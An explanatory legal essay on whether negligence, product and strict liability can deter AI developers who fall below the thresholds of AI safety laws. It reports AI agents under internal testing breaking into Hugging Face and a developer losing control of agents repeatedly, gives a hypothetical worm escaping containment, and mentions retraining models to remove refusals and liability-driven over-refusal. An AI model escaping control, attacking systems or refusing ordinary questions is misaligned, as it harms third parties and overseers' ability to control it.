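# Liability law as a backstop for hazardous AI developers below regulatory thresholds

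## What would lawsuits add where AI safety laws do not apply?

AI safety laws require developers of the most capable AI models to assess the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and to publish or report what they find. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws since 2024. The main duties apply only above a coverage threshold, which may be based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), annual revenue, or both. An uncovered developer is anyone who trains, modifies or releases a model below the threshold, whatever their size.

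Tort law has no such threshold. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Negligence, the most familiar tort, makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and it applies to a student with a laptop as much as to a large company. Lawsuits could therefore serve as a backstop, the remaining check on conduct that no safety regulation covers. How useful they would be depends on who falls outside the safety laws and whether the prospect of being sued changes what those people do.

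### Who the laws bind

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, classifies AI developers by compute and revenue. The text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

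Most of the act concerns large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for dangerous capabilities, secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

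A frontier developer with less revenue has far fewer duties. It must publish a short report giving its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report does not have to address the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train a model at the frontier and release it without publishing any assessment of what the model might do.

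Revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute test. A company that earns billions of dollars but trains with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53. The legislature chose this result, as earlier drafts covered some models below the compute threshold and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists dropping those models and raising the revenue threshold among the concessions to the bill's opponents, along with cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

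New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. As first signed, it had tests based on spending, and it also covered distilled models, smaller models that a developer trains on a larger one's output, if the compute cost more than $5 million (JD Supra). The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced those tests with California's two. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms that this version is final and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers, so this penalty clause does not enforce the duties of smaller ones. The act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications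 on other people's models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Illinois followed with a similar law in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which again applies only to large frontier developers.

The EU has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must take measures against dangers such as cyberattack and loss of human control. All other providers of general-purpose models must produce paperwork, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists as technical documentation, a copyright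 policy and a summary of the training content.

The EU threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider above it may contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model below it, but only if it finds out about the model. Neither California's act nor New York's lets an official bring a particular small model under the heavier duties. The EU threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would leave more developers uncovered.

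| Developer's position | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, published risk assessments, incident reports | Systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| More than 10^26 operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Short transparency report, incident reports, no false statements about risk | The same |
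| Between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, any revenue | None | The same |
| 10^25 operations or fewer, any revenue | None | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with more only if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |

This matters because compute tracks danger only loosely, and several common techniques loosen the link further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that building on an existing model, for example by distillation, can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times. On that estimate, a model at the EU's threshold could match one that would otherwise have needed 10^26 operations. The paper also finds that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to run a model can often train it with about a hundredth of the compute. These figures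 are rough because most of the underlying experiments had other purposes. California and New York have closed one route the paper describes by counting later fine-tuning (further training on selected data) towards the total, but neither law mentions the compute that went into a "teacher" model used for distillation or the compute used to run the finished product.

### What the legislatures found

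California's legislature knew about this gap when it passed SB 53 and chose not to close it. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

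The act provides for a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. But the Department of Technology, which conducts the review, must aim to ensure that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced developers. The review could easily lead to higher thresholds as the technology advances, and it is poorly suited to bringing a dangerous model from a small company under the act.

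The legislature also found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's legislature adopted the same finding, though not the one about smaller companies. "Due care" is a term from negligence law, so advocates of the backstop can fairly cite the finding as a sign that lawmakers expected more than disclosure to keep people safe. However, the finding covers only developers above 10^26 operations, because that is what "frontier developers" means in these statutes. Both states also made the broader finding that advanced AI systems could have catastrophic capabilities unless developers build them with careful diligence and reasonable precaution. These findings do not create duties by themselves.

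The California and New York acts both preserve people's existing rights and remedies, but neither gives accident victims a right to sue for breach of its safety duties. New York's act expressly rules out such suits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties. Someone hurt by a model in either state therefore has to bring an ordinary tort claim, whether or not the developer is above the thresholds.

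### Four uncovered developers

Four imaginary developers show how varied the people below the thresholds are.

A start-up has raised $300 million and has almost no revenue. It trains a general-purpose model with slightly under 10^25 operations, relying heavily on distillation, and sells access to it online. It has lawyers, a safety team of three, and investors who would notice a lawsuit.

A company of twenty people might build a specialised biology model that designs proteins for drug makers. The American laws would not cover this model however much compute it used, because they require a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A narrow model could still be highly useful to someone making a pathogen.

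Suppose a university laboratory publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, run and modify. The laboratory earns nothing from the release and cannot recall the copies. If the university is an accredited institution in New York, the RAISE Act exempts its academic research even above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A non-profit institute would have no such exemption, but would normally stay below the threshold anyway.

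Finally, an individual might download an open-weight model, retrain it over a weekend to stop refusing dangerous requests, and post the result under a pseudonym. If the original was a frontier model, the derivative may well be one too, since the statutes count the compute used in the original training run. But on the natural reading of both statutes, the individual is still not a frontier developer, because that status depends on how much computing power the person has used.

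### What a lawsuit is supposed to do

A tort suit begins after somebody has suffered harm. The injured person, the plaintiff, asks a civil court to order the defendant to pay damages, which are money to compensate for the loss. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. The plaintiff must show that each of these is more likely than not.

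*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a wide duty of care, which a person or company owes to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. In one of the paper's examples, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. A business that lost its machines would have to show that the containment was careless and that this worm did the damage, but not that the developer had reached any threshold for training operations or revenue.

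The coverage thresholds still affect such a case indirectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence. An uncovered developer has no such statute to breach, so the plaintiff has to use other evidence, such as industry practice and expert opinion, to show what reasonable care required.

Damages serve to compensate victims and to deter harm. Deterrence is the purpose that matters for a backstop, and it has to work before anyone is hurt. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm, probability multiplied by size, is $200,000. A round of safety tests costing $100,000 would reduce the chance to 1 in 4,000 and the expected harm to $50,000. The tests are worthwhile for society because they prevent $150,000 of expected harm, but a developer who will never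 have to pay for the harm would be spending $100,000 for other people's benefit.

Liability is meant to close that difference. If the developer must pay for whatever harm the model causes, running the tests saves it $150,000 in expected damages, which is enough to make them worth running. A negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive, because a developer that has run the tests has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the harm occurs. The tests then save it the full $200,000.

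The reasoning assumes that the developer can estimate the risk and expects to pay if it causes harm. If victims would win only half of such cases, a developer liable for all harm would expect the tests to save it $75,000, less than they cost, so it would rationally skip them.

Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that tort law has a real but secondary role in governing AI, and they would probably have chosen regulation if they could have only one. They valued lawsuits partly as a stopgap, when the United States had little regulation of frontier AI, and partly because a court can judge each case on its facts after the event, without a regulator having to predict which practices will be dangerous. The second advantage is especially useful below the thresholds, where nobody has listed which models to watch. But their article was about a handful of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind,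 and it deferred the question of people who fine-tune existing models. Now that states have begun to regulate those companies, the need for a stopgap is greatest among developers the article did not examine.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell set out the usual way of comparing regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Regulation imposes precautions in advance, while liability leaves them to the firm and charges it for the harm afterwards. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, how likely it is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He thought that knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, that inability to pay and escape from suit generally favour regulation, and that a combination would often do best. Developers in California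 and New York that the safety laws do not cover face only liability, so these factors determine how much it can achieve.

The case for liability is stronger when a firm understands its own activity better than any official could. A regulator that knows less will demand too much of some firms and too little of others, while a firm facing damages can act on what it knows. Shavell recognised an exception for risks that take special expertise or deliberate effort to discover. The biology company may understand its model better than any public agency does, but a person retraining a model at the weekend may have little idea what the result can do.

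The threat of a lawsuit has a limited deterrent effect because a developer cannot lose more than it has. In the example above, a developer worth $20 million would expect the $100,000 tests to save it only $15,000. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets and insurance fall short of the damages a court could award. The start-up's $300 million would cover less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage at which California's definition of a catastrophe starts.

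A developer may also never be sued. The harm may be spread across so many people that none of them finds it worthwhile to sue, may appear after the firm has closed, or may be impossible to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. With open weights, it is also hard to identify which copy did the damage and who had altered it.

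Regulation and lawsuits both take time and money from everyone involved, public and private. A regulator has to spend on inspections and paperwork even for developers that would never have hurt anyone, which becomes expensive when developers are numerous and mostly harmless. Courts spend nothing on a developer until someone sues. But the plaintiff has to find the money to start a suit, which can then take years, sometimes decades.

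## Can a small developer already be sued for harm its model helps cause?

An injured person in the United States can already bring a negligence suit against an AI developer of any size. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Product liability may also apply if courts decide that an AI model is a product. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would apply only if courts or legislatures extended it. A negligence suit is harder to win than to bring, especially when a criminal used the model to cause the harm.

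### What the plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a start-up sells online access to its model. A customer sets the model to work on a hospital's computer network, the model shuts down the wrong machines, and a patient dies. To win a negligence claim against the start-up, the patient's family has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The family should have little trouble showing that the start-up owed the patient a duty of care, even though the patient never dealt with the company. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, people ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Defendants seldom contest duty, according to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024).

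Breach may be harder to prove, since nobody may be able to explain why the model chose those machines. Some scholars have doubted that tort law can cope with such opaque systems. Abraham and Sharkey reply in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can judge the defendant's conduct by an objective standard without looking inside the model. For example, the family could argue that the start-up was careless to sell the model untested. The family would then have to prove causation, meaning that the patient would have lived if the start-up had taken care.

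Death, bodily injury and property damage count as damage, but financial loss often does not. If the shutdown had only cost the hospital a week's income, many courts would dismiss the claim, partly because they fear unlimited liability. A cyberattack that halts thousands of businesses without causing physical damage could leave most of its victims uncompensated. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cover economic and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

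A claim for ten thousand deaths may also be legally weaker than a claim for one. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair.

### What changes below the thresholds

The duty of care arises from creating a risk to other people, so a developer that falls below a coverage threshold still has it.

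A developer not covered by SB 53 could argue that the California legislature deliberately spared small companies and that courts should not impose the same burdens through negligence suits. The legislature did want to avoid burdening smaller companies, which gives this argument some support. But it also found that their models may pose catastrophic risk, and SB 53 preserves existing remedies. A judge might reasonably consult these findings when deciding how much care to expect from a small developer, but they are a weak basis for holding that it has no duty at all.

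The plaintiff does lose the use of negligence per se, a rule under which a court may treat the violation of a relevant safety statute as proof of carelessness. A family suing a large frontier developer could argue that the company breached SB 53 by ignoring its own published framework, though a court might reject the argument because the act is largely about disclosure. A family suing the start-up could not make this argument because the start-up has no framework. The start-up has probably published no risk assessment either, so the family's lawyers would have to obtain internal documents during the lawsuit.

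The start-up also loses evidence it could have used in its defense, because a developer that no safety law covers cannot show the jury that it complied with one. Compliance with a safety standard is persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive.

Ramakrishnan suggests a way to make breach easier to prove. In some accident cases, courts already let a jury infer carelessness from the event itself, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). He would extend this to AI models that clearly malfunction, so that a plaintiff could get the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. He offers several definitions of malfunction, including behaviour that would be criminal in a human and behaviour the developer specifically meant to prevent.

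His proposal would help the hospital patient's family more than the victims of deliberate misuse. A developer who retrains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests intends it to comply with them. If malfunction meant acting against the developer's intentions, the model would not be malfunctioning when it helped a poisoner.

### How careful a small developer must be

Courts do not lower the standard of care for beginners. Choi compares AI developers to drivers, whom courts hold to the same standard whether they are professional racers or newly licensed. Everyone who builds models, from hobbyists to paid experts, would have to know what a reasonably prudent model builder knows. Ignorance of a common safety technique would be no excuse, but reasonable care would not extend to new research that few people have put into practice.

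Following common industry practice does not always satisfy a developer's duty of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo. Like most tugboats, it had no working radio receiver, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo.

Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the comparison into a formula. A person who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the harm. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, B is compared with the reduction in expected harm. The $100,000 safety tests considered earlier would reduce expected harm by $150,000, so a developer that skipped them would be careless.

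This formula doesn't include the developer's wealth. A student with $5,000 would be as careless as a company with $300 million if each released the same model to the same public without the tests. A developer that cannot afford a reasonable precaution can still avoid liability by not releasing the model, or by releasing it more safely.

Small developers do benefit when their models pose less risk. If the chance of a $200 million accident were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $2,000, and the developer would not have to spend $100,000 to reduce it. A weaker model with few users may justify far less testing than a frontier system, but the developer may need to test the model to find out how much risk it poses.

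Juries usually judge reasonable care without using a formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, which gives a small developer some room to argue about its circumstances. Choi also expects reasonable care to vary with the type of model, its use and market conditions.

Plaintiffs could use large AI companies' published safety practices as evidence that a small developer was negligent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest companies to publish their safety frameworks, so any plaintiff's lawyer can read how they test for dangerous capabilities. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. A start-up could reply that a practice followed by three or four large companies is not yet an industry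 custom, or that its own model is far less capable. These replies are more convincing if the start-up skipped an expensive programme of laboratory experiments than if it skipped a cheap step, such as running a public set of safety tests.

Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tugboat case partly supports them, since it shows that a court may require more precautions than an industry usually takes, but the NIST framework is too imprecise for a court to apply. Choi points out that NIST lists broad principles in the framework, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure the risks. A plaintiff could use the framework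 to criticise a developer that had no process for managing risk, but not to show that a particular test was necessary.

Some uncertainty would remain even with better standards, because courts might adopt a more lenient test. Doctors and lawyers are generally liable only if they depart from their profession's established customs, and following a respectable minority school is enough to avoid liability. Choi thinks this approach may suit AI while practices are changing quickly. Under this test, an open-weight developer could defend a release by showing that careful people in the open-weight community do the same, even if the large closed laboratories would not.

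### When a criminal uses the model

Many feared catastrophes involve a person who deliberately misuses a model. Courts disagree about how far someone must guard against another person's crime. They often treat this as a question of duty, so a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears about the developer's precautions.

The case most helpful to victims is *United States v. Stevens* (Florida Supreme Court, 2008). As Ramakrishnan describes it, the court recognised that a party in possession of anthrax had a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill. An older rule in the Restatement also helps victims, because it says that a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

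Gun and car sales are contrary examples. The Restatement describes these as ordinary, socially accepted businesses, and warns against routinely letting juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts have also shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. States have differed over gun makers' responsibility for mass shootings, and they could also differ over AI developers' responsibility for harm.

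A developer whose dangerous model is stolen looks much like the holder of the anthrax. A developer that releases a model to the public looks more like the gun shop, because it chose to supply something with many lawful uses. Much may depend on the capability the criminal used. Few people would consider it ordinary business to give strangers a tool that designs pathogens, but a model that writes good emails can help a fraudster without being unusually dangerous. As dangerous capabilities become common, developers will find it easier to argue that releasing them is normal.

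Foreseeability could decide the remaining cases. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI developers will struggle to argue this when their own industry has warned about misuse for years. Choi considers the defence stronger when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original. Even then, removing a model's refusals is a familiar enough practice that the original developer might have been expected to anticipate it.

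There is also a broader dispute over whether developers of general-purpose models should be liable for misuse at all. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying technology. Ramakrishnan finds it indefensible to say that developers should have no liability for misuse, but accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty so that useful models remain available. Under a rule like Ng's, many small developers would not be liable for misuse, however dangerous their models were.

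A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from suits that treat them as the publisher of somebody else's content. Choi explains that it is doubtful whether this protection applies to AI, because the model, rather than a third-party user, generates the output. A website that hosts a model uploaded by a stranger might have a better claim to immunity, since somebody else supplied the model. That immunity could prevent a victim from suing the only solvent company connected with an anonymous release.

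Developers may also claim that the First Amendment protects a model's words or the publication of its weights. This defence would be strongest where the alleged harm came from information or advice, and weakest where an AI agent broke into a computer system. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

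### Where product liability runs out

Product liability would spare plaintiffs some of the work of proving carelessness. Under one test in California, the plaintiff must prove that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, a question the EU has resolved by legislation. A Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and the *Garcia* court treated a chatbot as one. In 2023 a California state court declined to treat social media platforms as products, but it let negligence claims against them proceed.

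Even if every court agreed that AI models were products, the supplier would still have to be in the business of selling or otherwise distributing them. Ramakrishnan identifies several situations that this requirement would exclude:

- **Stolen weights.** If an employee steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people, the developer has not supplied anything. The same is true if a foreign government intercepts the weights on their way to an official testing site.
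- **Non-commercial open release.** A company that gives a model away to attract customers may count as a commercial distributor. A developer with no commercial motive almost certainly does not.
- **Private access.** A developer might lend an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether criminals have infiltrated the tester's staff.
- **Internal use.** A model can injure outsiders while its developer is using it for research or any other task within the company.

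Negligence law can reach all of these, subject to the disputes about duty. Courts could instead extend product liability to them, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could become liable for a defect in the original. This could help reach small developers, but it would also make people liable who had no practical way to find the defect.

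Product liability is also a poor fit for a model that works as intended. If a company's staff fail to notice a customer planning an attack with its model, they have monitored the service badly, but a better design might not have helped. A useful biology model may be impossible to make safe for every user, in which case the careless act is giving it to the wrong person. And where courts define a defect by what consumers expect, a stranger hurt by a criminal may be unable to show one, because the consumer was the criminal and the model did what he expected.

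The gaps hurt victims less than the word "strict" suggests. Choi notes that most of modern product liability relies on ideas of reasonableness similar to those in negligence, so a plaintiff who can sue only for negligence often faces a similar inquiry with a heavier burden of proof.

### The four developers in court

The start-up is the easiest of the four to sue. It sells a service, so product liability could apply if the court regards the model as a product. It also controls the service after release and can watch for misuse, block customers and correct faults, so a plaintiff could allege that it carelessly failed to do any of these. If a customer used the model for a cyberattack, the start-up would probably argue that it had no duty to prevent the crime, and the outcome could vary by state.

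The biology company's liability would depend on how a dangerous user obtained the model. If thieves took it from a badly secured server, the victims could rely on *Stevens*. If the company sold it to a customer with no plausible research purpose, the victims could argue that it should have checked the customer, and the company would cite the car dealer and gun shop cases. Its position is weaker than a shop's because it has few customers and a much more specialised product, so checking buyers would be comparatively cheap. A product liability claim would probably fail unless the model had a defect beyond performing its intended task well.

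The university laboratory's release is not commercial, so negligence is the remaining claim. The researchers cannot recall the weights once they publish them, so they have to take any precautions beforehand. A plaintiff might argue that they should have tested the model for dangerous capabilities or shared it only with other researchers. The university would probably be liable for what its employees did in the course of their work, although a public university may have some immunity under state law. A judge might also narrow the researchers' duty of care in order to protect open research, which lets outsiders study models and build defences.

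The individual who removes a model's refusals has the weakest excuse. Courts are reluctant to hold people responsible for failing to prevent crimes by others, but Choi notes an exception for those who actively increased the danger, and this person did so on purpose. Being an amateur would not lower the standard of care. Product liability would almost certainly not apply, because the person posted the model for free. A court could well find negligence, but the victims would first have to identify the person.

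### The lawsuits so far

*Garcia*, the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a foundation model, concerned a teenager's suicide. The trial court refused to dismiss it in 2025. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company had been careless. The ruling on products does not bind other courts, and it concerned harm to the product's own user, while victims of a catastrophe would more often be people who had not used the product.

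*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows what evidence of breach can look like. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch a model before Google launched a rival. OpenAI's answer stated that he already had a mental illness, which bears on causation. The parents criticise human decisions as well as the chatbot's behaviour, so their complaint could serve as a template for suing a developer that did no safety testing.

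In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

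California's suit of 16 November 2026 involves a danger closer to those that AI safety laws address. It concerns a July attack in which about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which involves interference with rights shared by a community. The state did not sue for negligence, and product liability would be of little use because OpenAI was using the agents itself.

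California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

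The state could also use these legal theories against a small business, without waiting for an injured person to sue. They apply less clearly to a hobbyist, who may have no business practices to challenge. The civil penalty is a modest $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A court might count 80 incidents as 80 violations, in which case each defendant would owe $200,000. The court orders and surrender of profits that the state has requested could matter much more.

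Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They cite past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings about the technology (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). An order against these five companies would not bind developers below the thresholds.

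All these suits target large companies, with the partial exception of Character Technologies, a start-up sued alongside Google. The early cases Ramakrishnan lists involve similar developers, namely Character Technologies, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. He lists only examples, so there may be suits against smaller developers. But the best-known cases provide no ruling on how much care a court would expect from a university laboratory or a person working alone.

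## Would liability without proof of fault make developers more careful?

Under strict liability, an injured person would not have to prove that an AI developer was careless, but would still have to prove that its model caused the harm. American courts already apply strict liability in a few settings. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of dynamite blasting and pet tigers in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Someone hit by flying rubble or bitten by a neighbour's tiger can recover damages no matter how careful the blaster or owner was.

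Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson, want to extend this treatment to some AI. They argue that some risk remains after a developer has taken every known precaution, and that victims cannot see what went wrong inside the company or its model. Weil adds that a court hearing a negligence claim judges the developer's precautions but not its decision to build the model. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, replies to each point.

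### What changes for a developer that can pay

In the earlier example, $100,000 of safety tests reduced a model's expected harm from $200,000 to $50,000. A developer that can pay for any harm it causes will run those tests under either negligence or strict liability. Once it has run them, it owes nothing under negligence, so strangers bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm too.

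Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something (the level of care) and how much of it they do, if any (the level of activity). Suppose the developer expects to make $30,000 from releasing the model, after paying for the tests. Under negligence it will release the model, even though the expected harm to strangers exceeds its gain. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $20,000, so it would hold the model back or look for a safer way to offer it.

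Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions. If $20,000 of research would produce a filter that halves the remaining risk, a strictly liable developer would save $25,000 in expected damages by doing the research. A negligence rule gives the developer no such reason, because a court is unlikely to call a developer careless for lacking a filter that nobody had invented. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this incentive a major advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

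These calculations all assume that the developer can pay; Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the better incentives when it cannot.

It is harder to show how much risk remains after reasonable care. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, uses the example of software that selected hospital patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and so overlooked many Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. The manufacturer and outside researchers found a change that reduced the bias by 84%. Henson treats the other 16% as a risk that reasonable care could not remove, but the first repair may just have been incomplete. She also accepts that a court might find the original harm foreseeable, which would make it suitable for a negligence claim.

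Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, similarly calls the July attack on Hugging Face a perfect example of a danger that developers cannot fully control. But he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to learn that it was responsible. Those facts would support an ordinary negligence claim.

### Can releasing a model be careless in itself?

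Weil's *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), which Ramakrishnan quotes, concerns failures that come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil argues that negligence claims fail in these cases because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken.

For example, a truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the shops puts more pedestrians at risk than one who drives straight there. But as long as he drove carefully, hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing the longer route.

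Ramakrishnan answers that people tolerate unnecessary drives but not the release of AI systems that may well behave dangerously. Courts have also found fault with the decision to supply something. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks the impossibility defence would invite punitive damages, since it amounts to admitting that the company released something it could not control.

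He is probably right that a jury could punish a reckless release, but close decisions are harder to judge. The drug in *Lance* was allegedly too dangerous for any patient, whereas most AI models have many harmless uses. Judges can also rule that a company has no duty to refrain from making a product. In the example above, the release did $20,000 more harm than good, based on estimates that nobody could make precisely. A jury would be unlikely to detect so small a difference, but a strictly liable developer would have a reason to work it out.

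### Benefits the developer does not collect

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if frontier AI systems do more good than harm, building them should be profitable. This is true only if developers collect enough of the benefits. Suppose the model in the example would also provide $100,000 of value to people who never pay for it. The release would then be worth $80,000 to society, but a strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $20,000 and would cancel it.

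Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot charge for many of their uses. He expects strict liability to affect models' individual answers as well as decisions about release. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody used its model's advice on medicine doses to harm themselves, it would train the model to refuse such questions far too often, including from worried parents.

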